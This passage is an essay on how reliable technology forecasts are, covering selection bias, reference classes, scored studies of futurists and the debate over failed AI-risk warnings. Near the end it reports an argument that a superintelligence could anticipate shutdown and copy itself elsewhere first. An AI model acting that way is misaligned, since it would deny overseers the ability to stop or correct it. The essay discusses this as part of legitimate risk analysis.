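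The jelly baby in Hubbard's example comes out of the packet at random, and this matters more than Pace allowed. Someone who knows so little about conceptual reasoning that every hit rate from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely would give the next anticipation a 50 percent chance of success. One success drawn at random raises that estimate to 67 percent, a large change for one case, but one success found by searching through 200 cases raises it only to 50.2 percent.

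Pace is still right about people who start from an extreme theory. Anyone who believed that leading experts never misjudge a technology by decades has to give up that belief after one genuine counterexample, however it was found. Aird agreed that small samples can be valuable, but answered that in this dispute it mattered more whether the sample was representative.

### When a spectacular success is a bad sign

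Management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a remembered success can count against the person who had it, whereas the argument so far has treated it as weak evidence in that person's favor. They use a formal model to show that an accurate prediction of an extreme event may indicate poor judgment, and they report that two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal* fit the model.

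The reason, according to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls. Suppose, as an invented example, that the yearly change in a price follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of one point, so that it rises by more than two points in only about 2 percent of years. Two forecasters receive the same hint about next year's change, and the error in the hint also has a standard deviation of one point. Half of the variation in the hints is then noise, so the best forecast is half of the hinted change. A sober forecaster halves the hint, while an excitable one repeats it in full.

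In years when the price rises by more than two points, the excitable forecaster has predicted such a rise 64 percent of the time, and the sober one only 6 percent. A magazine that wants to profile someone who predicted the rise will therefore nearly always choose the excitable one. But the excitable forecaster's average squared error over all years is twice as large, and more than four in five of their predictions of a big rise are false alarms.

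The *Wall Street Journal* data covered experts' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from mid-2002 to mid-2005. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports that the experts known for a big win against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the longer term. A reviewer on the blog Daily Speculations objected that the period was short and wondered whether the starting date had been chosen to suit the thesis. The review gives no evidence for that suspicion, but the complaint about length is fair. Three years contain few extreme events, and one or two of them could have decided who looked prescient, though the mechanism does not depend on those three years.

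In the Harvard Business Review interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell said that people naturally want advice on the next bet from somebody who has made a fortune from one idea. But he thinks the idea was probably one hit among many failures.

This applies to Szilard only in part. He got his conditional from an inference that any physicist could check, whereas the excitable forecaster gets extreme predictions by reading too much into a noisy hint. Szilard's hopes for beryllium are closer to that pattern. The pattern fits famous technological prophets as a group better, because people who publish startling ideas about machines that don't exist are probably bolder than the average careful reasoner. If so, the prophets we remember are mostly the bold ones, and their other predictions deserve less trust than their fame suggests.

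### Which class Szilard belongs to

Before counting the misses, someone has to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. Every case belongs to many such sets, and their hit rates differ. An insurer faces the same *reference class problem* with a woman of sixty who smokes and swims every morning, because women of sixty, smokers and daily swimmers all have different death rates.

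Szilard's 1933 idea was physics, and physicists have an excellent record when they apply well-tested laws to simple objects, as in predicting eclipses. It was also armchair thought, since Szilard had done no experiment, and armchair thought includes every paper design for a perpetual motion machine.

We can also try to count how often Szilard's own judgment was right. He was right about the conditional, the neutrons from fission and the use of graphite, and wrong about beryllium and indium. Ord adds an episode from May 1940, when the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper on getting explosive power from the common form of uranium by turning it into what is now called plutonium. Szilard realized that the new element would be chemically different from uranium, so nobody would have to do the enormous work of separating two forms of the same metal.

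That makes four hits and two misses, or 67 percent. If the paired neutrons in his patent count as a separate miss, the figure drops to 57 percent. Either way, historians recorded these episodes because they belong to the story of the bomb, so the count has the same selection bias as the fame of the original idea.

A believer will tend to call Szilard's method careful physics and a skeptic will call it speculation, and both are right. One reasonable response is to narrow the class to cases that share whatever probably made the reasoning succeed, such as premises that experimenters had already tested. But narrow classes contain few cases. The narrowest contains only Szilard's idea, so its hit rate of 100 percent is uninformative. Fixing the class before looking at the results also helps, because nobody can then redraw it to exclude a failure. Sometimes the choice of class doesn't matter, because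 all the plausible ones have similar hit rates.

The more narrowly we define the class to fit what made Szilard successful, the less his success supports other kinds of prediction. "Deductions from conservation laws and the measured properties of particles" is probably a very reliable class, but it excludes an argument about what a future AI would want. "Arguments from general principles about technologies that nobody has built" includes both that argument and Szilard's idea, but nobody can infer the hit rate of that class from his case.

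### Two thermonuclear calculations

People who discuss this subject rarely count all the predictions, including the wrong ones, but Ord comes close. He describes two calculations. In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists under Oppenheimer was studying whether an atomic explosion could set off a fusion reaction in a bomb. Teller noticed that the same heat might start one in the air or the sea, which could then spread around the world. The group calculated that this could not happen, and it didn't. The second calculation predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb test would yield 5 million tons of TNT, but Ord gives the actual yield as 15 million.

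Suppose these were the only two important thermonuclear calculations of the period. The record would be one right and one wrong, a hit rate of 50 percent with no forgotten failures. Such a record is about 13 times more likely if the true rate is 50 percent than if it is 2 percent. Two cases with nothing left out are therefore far better evidence than one success found among 200. But with only two cases, someone who began by thinking every hit rate equally likely would end up 95 percent sure only that the true rate lay between 9 and 91 percent.

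Whether Bravo was a miss depends on how accurate a calculation has to be. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an article written soon after the test, gives an expected yield of 4 to 6 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and an actual one of about 14. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) puts the yield at roughly twice what the designers expected. The designers were right that the bomb would work, and their yield estimate was also right if an answer within a factor of ten is good enough. That accuracy was not good enough in the Pacific in 1954, where the fallout poisoned several hundred people. It may have been good enough for the study of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, if the margin of safety was wide. A commenter on Bayesian Investor's *The Precipice* (2020), a review of Ord's book, brought up Bravo as a reason to doubt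 the ignition study, and another rightly asked how wrong the Bravo estimate had been.

The usual explanation for the error, that the designers wrongly treated lithium-7 as inert, is false. Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, agree that its scientists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. The laboratory's estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when the laboratory recalculated the explosion with modern programs, it found that reactions in lithium-7 had added little to the yield, and a colleague at the rival laboratory in Livermore got similar results. Bates and Chadwick can only guess at the real cause, perhaps a poor description of how the materials behaved under extreme pressure, and they think it may never be fully understood. For Ord's purposes, an unknown cause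 is worse than an overlooked reaction in lithium, which would be no great reason to doubt a calculation about air. No one can rule out that an unknown flaw affected both calculations.

The two calculations were probably not equally hard. The physicist Hans Bethe, who took part in the 1942 discussions, told the journalist John Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that the worry about the atmosphere was "absolute nonsense". *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which severely criticizes other reassurances of this kind, finds the physicists' written analysis convincing because it rests on well-established principles. It also notes that the physicists admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. Ord answers that the designers of Bravo spent much longer on their calculation, knew more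 about fusion, and still got it wrong. Their error is a good reason for humility, but showing that a process falls well short of sustaining itself is easier than predicting exactly how much energy a complicated device will release.

The denominator is not complete either. According to *Experiment in Annihilation*, the American hydrogen explosion of November 1952 released more than five times the energy its creators had predicted. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the risks of particle colliders, names Castle Romeo, a later test than Bravo, as another that exceeded its predicted yield. If both count as misses, the record falls to one hit in four. But tests that performed as predicted caused no scandal, and few people outside the weapons laboratories have had reason to write about them. In this case failures are more likely to be remembered than successes, so the true hit rate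 may well be higher than one in four.

Ord does not conclude that the world had a 50 percent chance of burning. His argument concerns how far to trust a calculation that finds a very small risk, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set it out formally. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has given the probability *if its argument is sound*. With *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the soundness of the argument, the probability that people actually care about is

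*P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)*

In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If such arguments were sound only half the time, as in Ord's pair, the same reasoning would give a risk of one in 2,000.

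Ord and colleagues estimate *P(A)*, the reliability of the argument, from counts that include the failures. They cite a statistical model suggesting that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a random sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. None of these figures was measured on arguments about unbuilt technology, but even the lowest would far outweigh an estimate of one in a billion.

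The formula also lowers very high probabilities. Suppose someone argues that a disaster is 99 percent likely, and arguments of that kind are sound half the time. Anyone who would otherwise put the risk at 10 percent should then put it at about 55 percent.

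## How technology forecasts fare when the sample is fixed in advance

Several researchers have chosen sets of old forecasts by rules that ignored which ones had come true, then scored every forecast in the set or asked experts to. The hit rates they found range from 3 to 76 percent, and much of that range comes from differences in scoring.

### Four samples

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts grade the whole list on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 3 meant "not yet", and 5 meant "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45 percent met that standard.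 The experts gave good grades to the forecasts of pervasive business computing and of satellites broadcasting directly to homes, and some of their worst grades to human hibernation. Muehlhauser noted in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, that many of the forecasts were ambiguous and that the experts differed greatly over how many had come true.

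In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, took up the economist Tyler Cowen's question of how well past thinkers predicted the future if we don't just select those famous for having been right. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he looked up the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, who were Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He left out their novels because those are what people remember them for. The consultancy Arb Research collected about a third of their nonfiction and scored the technology predictions in it. Among those that looked at least thirty years ahead, it judged 171 right, 218 wrong and 69 ambiguous or near misses. Karnofsky ignores the last group, which gives a hit rate of 44 percent. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated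 ones. The sample is not entirely free of selection for success, since Clarke is also famous for proposing communications satellites.

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much gloomier result the same year. Working alone, Luu chose eight futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. Only three had made enough checkable predictions to calculate a hit rate, and their rates were 3, 7 and 10 percent. The other five had mostly made predictions that were too vague or were about dates still in the future. Luu also found people with better records, but had picked them from memory and warns that this introduces bias.

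The highest figure, an average score of 0.76, comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described the weapons of 2020, chose five, including an adventure novel, and extracted 81 statements. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a tested system, and could give partial credit. The judges scored the statements before 2020, so a few of the misses may since have become hits.

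Some of the 81 statements were easy to get right, such as the forecast that cruise missiles would be stealthy, made when stealth aircraft were already flying. Others nearly contradict each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected no such guns on air or ground vehicles, so one of the two was almost bound to be right. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) cites the figure as a reason for NATO to use such forecasts when it manages research. The original study is incomplete for that purpose because, as its authors acknowledge, they did not count the technologies that appeared by 2020 but that no one in the sample had forecast.

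### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky and Luu studied different people, so both could be right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the only futurist whose record they both discuss, and they disagree about him too. Volunteers had rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky counts almost three ratings of false or weakly false for every rating of true or weakly true. Luu averages the ratings of each prediction and finds only three predictions whose average rounds to "true".

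Luu's test is severe. A prediction that eight of ten raters call true and two call weakly false averages 1.6 and fails. But Luu is right that a total of all the ratings doesn't show what share of the predictions came true, because the volunteers chose which predictions to skip, so some count more than others.

| Forecasts | Lenient scoring | Strict scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's, from a list on Wikipedia | 86 percent (a business partner's figure) | 7 percent (Luu) |
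| Kurzweil's, made in 1999 about 2019 | About 25 percent (share of ratings that were at least weakly true) | 3 percent (average rating rounds to "true") |
| The three novelists' | 44 percent (ambiguous cases left out) | 37 percent (ambiguous cases count as misses) |
| Military technology for 2020 | 89 percent (a promising line of research) | 73 percent (judged more than half true) |

The scoring of near misses explains little of the disagreement. Luu counts them as misses and Karnofsky leaves them out, but even if every ambiguous case were counted as a miss, the novelists' hit rate would fall only to 37 percent, still far above 10 percent.

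What counts as a prediction matters more. Asimov wrote that people "may well" use the computer's ability to foster human creativity to the fullest, and Arb scored this as unambiguously right. Luu would not have scored it at all, because a statement that something may happen is true whether or not it happens. Arb also credited the forecast that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent, which Luu considers too safe to count. Arb itself describes the predictions as usually very vague.

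Counting hedged predictions can change a writer's success rate substantially. Suppose a writer makes 20 firm predictions, of which 2 come true, and 15 hedged ones, of which 12 look right afterward. The success rate is 10 percent if only the firm predictions are scored and 40 percent if all 35 are. That difference is roughly the gap between Luu's and Karnofsky's figures.

Kott and Perconti instead rewrote hedged forecasts as flat statements. A claim that a technology might be available by 2020, given enough progress in research, became a prediction that it would be. This gives a cautious forecaster too much blame if the technology fails to appear and too much credit if it does.

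Luu's rule is the best one for measuring how often people's firm predictions come true, but it ignores hedged predictions and treats a device that arrives a year late like one that never arrives. Some of this criticism doesn't undermine Karnofsky's more modest conclusion that the novelists did better than blind guessing, because several of their correct predictions were specific. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books.

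Judges can also be too harsh out of ignorance. Gavin Leech, who worked on the Arb study, often smirked at an old claim before realizing that it had come true under a different name. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80 percent of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right, but that is a lenient standard. Wells is also famous as a prophet, so we can learn little from his record about forecasters who weren't selected for their success.

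### Missing probabilities and baselines

Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better studies and concluded, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, that it is difficult to learn much from these records, partly because the forecasts are imprecise. For example, a 1964 forecast said that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000. Judges could score this differently depending on whether they take it to mean one universal vaccine, a vaccine against several diseases, or widespread vaccination against the important ones.

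A second reason is that forecasters seldom gave probabilities. A forecaster who gets half of their predictions right is well calibrated if they were 50 percent confident in each, but badly overconfident if they were 90 percent confident. Kahn and Wiener came closer than most to giving a number when they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind their list. They also printed a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds of up to five to one, or 83 percent. Muehlhauser infers that they must have been more than 83 percent confident in each item on the main list. If so, a hit rate of 45 percent means that they were far too confident, though their ideas could still have had value.

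The records also lack a *baseline*, a simple rival method to compare the forecasts with. Nobody in 1967 asked a group of ordinary engineers about the same hundred innovations. They might have got 20 percent right, or 60 percent, so we cannot say whether 45 percent shows any skill. Muehlhauser adds that the facts needed to check a forecast are sometimes unavailable, that forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, that the studies rarely show which methods helped, and that past forecasting exercises may not resemble present ones. He commissioned a follow-up in which Mullins aimed to check at least 400 forecasts of ten years or more, but found its results hard to learn from too.

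The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 avoided several of these problems. Its organizers asked 169 people for forecasts on precisely worded questions. Some participants were experts on the subject and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6 percent. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance and experts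 8.6 percent.

Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would miss all four of these outcomes, so they are not four independent mistakes. Other evidence shows the same error, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems.

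The tournament's participants erred in the other direction on green technology, expecting it to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. So we cannot correct technology forecasts by assuming that they are always too bold or always too timid.

The tournament also compared forecasters with two baselines, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either baseline, although they did much better than educated members of the public. The median of their forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts but still showed no advantage over extending the trend. These results are weaker evidence for present purposes because all 38 questions resolved within about three years, and many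 concerned rare events or slow trends, which simple rules predict well.

### Feasibility, timing and consequences

A single hit rate also doesn't show which kinds of prediction people were good at. In an earlier post, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gave his impressions from reading many old predictions and histories of invention. He thought that futurists who respected known physics had judged what was feasible far better than most educated people of their day, but had often expected advances too soon. He also thought they had shown little ability to predict long-term social consequences or which working inventions would sell.

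He described these as impressions and asked for a systematic survey. They also rest partly on technologies whose feasibility nobody had settled, for which he looked at whether informed opinion was moving toward the futurists. That is a much weaker test than a working device. A commenter who had read Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits* concluded from it that most predictions are wrong in every technical field.

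Some of the counts support his impression. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technological change itself. Arb's figures show the same difference. The three novelists were right 51 percent of the time, leaving out ambiguous cases, when they predicted only what technology would be able to do, and 35 percent of the time when they predicted how it would interact with the economy or culture. Each of the three was less accurate on the second kind of prediction.

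The difference between feasibility and timing also helps explain why published hit rates vary so much. Fye and colleagues (2013) found that only 14 percent of forecasts reaching eleven or more years ahead succeeded, far below the 76 percent Kott and Perconti found for military technology. But Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event occurred within 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1980 for the year 2000 had to come true between 1994 and 2006. Kott and Perconti used a much easier test, counting a technology that existed at any time up to their assessment. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

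One item on Kahn and Wiener's list shows that a forecast can miss even when the technology works. Albright's experts gave one of their lowest grades to the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. The United States had already dug a crater about 100 meters deep in Nevada this way in 1962, but hardly anyone was willing to accept the fallout.

### Derivations, trend lines and guesses

None of these studies measures how often conceptual reasoning succeeds, because their samples mix forecasts based on it with forecasts made in other ways. The 45 percent figure, for example, gives equal weight to forecasts with very different grounds. The forecast of pervasive business computing extended a trend that was plain in 1967, while satellite broadcasting to homes was predictable from the laws of orbits and radio. The forecast of human hibernation was mostly a hope, encouraged by hibernation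 in animals.

Many of the correct forecasts probably extended existing trends. Kott and Perconti report that about 80 percent of the list's forecasts on computers and communication were correct, against less than about 50 percent in every other field. Albright's explanation was that forecasters in 1967 could see computing and communication getting steadily better and cheaper. Military forecasts follow a similar pattern, with an average score of 0.87 for technologies that handle information and 0.65 for those with physical effects.

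Arb's difficulty ratings partly separate trend extrapolations from other predictions. The highest rating was for prescient predictions with no trend to go on, and the second highest was for those that were above trend or oddly detailed. Karnofsky combines these two groups, in which the novelists were right 25 times and wrong 37 times, a 40 percent success rate. But a lucky guess with no trend behind it gets the same rating as a careful derivation. Karnofsky's impression is that the novelists gave little or no reasoning, so most of these predictions were probably guesses.

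It is therefore unclear whether derivations do better or worse than the average forecast. Luu found that the people with good records had deep knowledge of their subject, which suggests that derivations by specialists do better, but those people were picked from memory. Wise found that accuracy was unrelated to specific expertise and at best weakly related to general technical expertise.

The studies are more useful for estimating how many derivations were attempted. Arb found 458 long-range predictions in about a third of three writers' nonfiction. If the rest is similar, those three people made about 1,400. Nobody has counted how many rested on a derivation, but even one in twenty would be 70. Thousands of physicists and engineers probably published fewer predictions each but derived more of them. A few hundred derivations of unbuilt devices is therefore a cautious estimate for the twentieth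 century, and a thousand or more would not be surprising. In a thousand independent attempts, a method that is right only once in 200 tries would have about a 99 percent chance of at least one success.

### A study of derivations alone

*Exploratory engineering*, as the engineer Eric Drexler calls it, is the nearest thing to a class of pure derivations. An exploratory engineer uses established science to analyze a device that nobody can yet build, and leaves wide safety margins so that moderate errors don't change the conclusion. The aim is to show that at least one design would work, without saying when anyone will build it or whether it is the best one.

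Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) defends the method with two successes, Tsiolkovsky's rocket and Clarke's communications satellites. Clarke's idea needed a satellite that stays above one point on the equator, so it must circle the Earth in the time *T* that the Earth takes to turn once. Newton's laws then determine its distance *r* from the Earth's center:

*r³ = GMT² / 4π²*

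Here *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the Earth's mass. The result is about 42,000 kilometers from the Earth's center, or 36,000 above the ground, and three satellites at that height can cover nearly the whole globe. Clarke was about nineteen years early. Epoch AI admits that it selected its examples to make the point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts.

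To see the failed attempts, researchers would have to start from a list of derivations instead of a list of famous people. They could take every article in certain engineering journals from, say, 1900 to 1960, and all surviving patent applications from those years, including refused ones. They would keep each one that argued from stated premises that an unbuilt device would work, and draw a hundred at random. Perpetual motion machines would stay in if their inventors had given an argument. Several versions of one idea would count once.

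Before anyone looked up the outcomes, the researchers would write down what each author claimed about feasibility, timing and behavior, which premises experimenters had already tested, and what would count as success within fifty years. Other judges would then check what happened and, to exclude lucky guesses, whether each successful device worked for the reason the author gave. As a baseline, the researchers could record what other specialists of the time thought of the same devices. A hundred independent cases would estimate the hit rate to within about 10 percentage points, enough to distinguish a method that works half the time from one that works a tenth of the time.

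Drexler's own best-known proposal shows where such a study would run into trouble. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described *molecular assemblers*, tiny machines that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place. One worry is that heat makes everything at that scale shake. For an arm of stiffness *k* at temperature *T*, the typical displacement of the tip is

*x = √(k_B T / k)*

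where *k_B* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature and a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter, *x* is about 0.02 nanometers, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom. So an arm that stiff could aim accurately enough, and anyone who accepts ordinary physics should accept this step.

The chemist Richard Smalley objected to a different step. He argued that controlling a chemical reaction would require more tiny fingers than could fit around one spot, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his machines would not use such fingers, and that the ribosome assembles proteins in every living cell without them. But ribosomes work in water with flexible molecules, while Drexler's more advanced designs were stiff machines in a vacuum, so the ribosome proves only part of his claim.

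Nobody has built such an assembler or shown that it is impossible. On the scale Albright's experts used, the forecast would probably get "not yet", which counts as a miss. Luu would leave it unscored because it has no deadline. Kott and Perconti's judges might give partial credit for laboratory tools that can move single atoms. The lack of a working assembler is weak evidence of impossibility if few people have seriously tried to make one.

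A fair study would score the tested steps separately and report unresolved devices as their own group. If 25 of the hundred devices worked, 35 failed and 40 remained unresolved, the hit rate for feasibility would be between 25 and 65 percent. A fifty-year deadline would remove that uncertainty, but the study would then measure whether someone built each device in time rather than whether it can work.

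The work would be slow but feasible. Arb's project took around eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting texts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long surpassed, repeat part of the project on one article by Asimov. The model's list matched ten of Arb's fourteen predictions, and seven of those ten received the same score. Models could do much of the searching and sorting, but like human judges they already have information about which devices exist, so the rule for choosing the derivations has to be fixed before they start.

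## Whether lists of failed warnings are cherry-picked in the same way

Skeptics about AI risk also have lists, made up of *failed warnings*, or false predictions that a technology would do great harm. In June 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued at the Munk Debate in Toronto against the motion that AI poses an existential threat. He said that Socrates opposed writing because people would lose their memories, and that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press. His opponent Yoshua Bengio answered that AI is unlike earlier inventions because it could design improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had made the same argument about computers fifty years before, and that they had once thought nobody could breathe on a train going 50 kilometers an hour.

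That month the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that "every new technology that matters" had set off a moral panic, and gave electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as examples. He relied for this history on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper clippings about the supposed dangers of things like bicycles and elevators. LeCun cited the same collection. Andreessen concedes that many technologies have had bad outcomes, and he argues separately that AI cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive.

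### The argument from past panics

The historical argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have usually overestimated the danger of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people are probably overestimating the danger of AI.

A list of failed warnings is most persuasive when it comes with an explanation of why people would keep making the same mistake. The Pessimists Archive newsletter quotes the novelist Douglas Adams, who joked that whatever exists when you are born seems natural, whatever is invented before you turn thirty-five seems exciting, and whatever is invented later seems against the natural order of things. If people react this way, they will fear new technology whether or not it is dangerous, and the fear of AI may be another example.

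If people panic about every important technology, the panic about AI is no evidence of either danger or safety, just as a smoke alarm that rings every evening is no evidence of whether the house is on fire. To conclude that AI is probably safe, a skeptic also has to know that most important technologies are safe, which nobody can learn from a list of panics.

Adams's rule doesn't fit the AI debate very well either. LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio for their work on neural networks, were both well over thirty-five in 2023 and had spent decades building the technology. Hinton left Google that spring to speak freely about its dangers, while LeCun was not worried.

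### What the clippings leave out

The premise that people usually overestimate danger depends on how the listed examples were chosen. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where they were in the Pessimists Archive.

Admirers of the Pessimists Archive have more or less answered him. Andrew Ng, in an endorsement the Archive reprints, praised it for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations". Feifer (2018), who made a podcast of the same name with the Archive's founder, had been reading old warnings about dozens of innovations "now taken for granted", and wrote in the *Washington Post* that the record of technological fear-mongering "is not strong". But people take a technology for granted only after it has turned out to be tolerable, so these warnings were selected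 by how the technology turned out.

Suppose 100 technologies attracted serious warnings and 70 of them proved safe. Someone who collects only the warnings about those 70 will have a list in which every warning was wrong. If only 10 had proved safe, the list would be shorter, but every warning on it would still be wrong.

Warnings that came true are easy to find. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded gasoline would poison people too gradually for anyone to notice in time. Szilard feared atomic bombs years before any existed. Slow Boring's *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy* lists other harmful inventions, including cigarettes, crack and cheap fentanyl. It criticizes Andreessen for inferring, in a later manifesto, that every advance is good because technology has had a great net benefit. A reader replied that techno-optimists simply don't trust activists and officials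 to decide which technologies to allow. That position is more defensible, but it concerns who should decide and doesn't imply that AI is safe.

Andreessen could answer that he selected technologies for their importance, not their safety. That would be a good rule, but he didn't follow it, since his list omits nuclear weapons, which are also important. Selecting for importance also favors safer technologies, because people tend to abandon technologies that prove too dangerous, and abandoned technologies rarely become important. Airships, for example, might have been on the list if they had been less prone to fire.

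*Techno-Optimism Archive* (Łukasik, 2026) instead collects promises from the historical press that new technologies would cure social, political, moral and economic problems. Anyone who reasoned from this archive as LeCun did from the clippings would have to conclude that people are probably exaggerating AI's benefits.

### Failure and repair

A skeptic can accept all this and still reply that many technologies on the list were dangerous at first, and that engineers made them safe by learning from their failures. Fuel fires destroyed many early vehicles, and designers responded with firewalls and fire-suppression systems. If so, the list is evidence that people are good at repairing dangerous technology, which would be a better reason for optimism about AI than the failure of earlier warnings, such as Victorian fears about trains.

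LeCun himself makes this argument. In an interview before the debate, he told Griffiths (2023) that asking today how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 for safe turbojets. He expects developers to start with systems considerably less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and make them smarter step by step. He said that if developers cannot make such a system safe, they will not build it. In February 2026, he still expected machines to surpass human intelligence gradually, over decades, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026).

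Repair works only if people survive each failure, notice it and correct it before the next one. After Chicago burned in 1871, its inhabitants rebuilt it with stricter rules about wooden buildings. Suppose a technology goes through ten serious failures before engineers get it right. People have a 99 percent chance of reaching the safe version if each failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being irreparable, but only a 35 percent chance if each has a one-in-ten chance.

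The dispute between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is largely about this. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. LeCun assumes, among other things, that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history, and one of Yampolskiy's premises is that existential risks allow no second chance. They agree that extinction is unacceptable and about the present state of the technology, but disagree about matters such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The clippings can't settle the question of recovery, because people recovered from the failures of every technology in them.

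Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, also think humanity would probably get only one chance. They consider the idea that people could stop a dangerous AI at several checkpoints, but argue that a superintelligence would expect people to try to switch it off and could copy itself elsewhere first. They are more hopeful about stopping before anyone builds one, though developers would have to recognize the danger and cooperate. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined. In arguing against the later checkpoints, Swoboda and colleagues assume a machine that far exceeds people at almost everything. LeCun denies that such a machine would appear before people had practiced on weaker ones. Past repairs are a fair precedent for AI if he is right about the pace, and otherwise have little bearing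 on it.

### Coffee and the chain reaction

Scott Alexander's 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the source of the lottery objection, began as a complaint about the argument that AI must be safe because people once feared coffee needlessly. Alexander thought this was no better than arguing that AI is a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He then noticed that a hostile reader could describe Russell's use of Rutherford the same way, as arguing that superintelligent AI is possible because at least one thing was possible.

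Alexander proposed a charitable reading that fits both stories. Each may remind people of many similar cases. Coffee may remind them of the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and Rutherford of the experts who said that no heavier-than-air machine would fly. But people can just as easily remember tobacco, which they feared too little, or perpetual motion, which experts rightly called impossible. Alone, the coffee story shows only that a fear can be wrong, and the Rutherford story only that an expert's denial can be. To prove more, someone who uses the coffee story has to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and someone who uses Rutherford has to show that failed denials are more common than correct ones.

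Alexander thinks that nobody has shown either, that doing so may be impossible in principle, and that requiring it would eliminate more than 90 percent of discourse. This seems too pessimistic, because researchers have scored whole samples of technology forecasts, and some have also tried to count false alarms.

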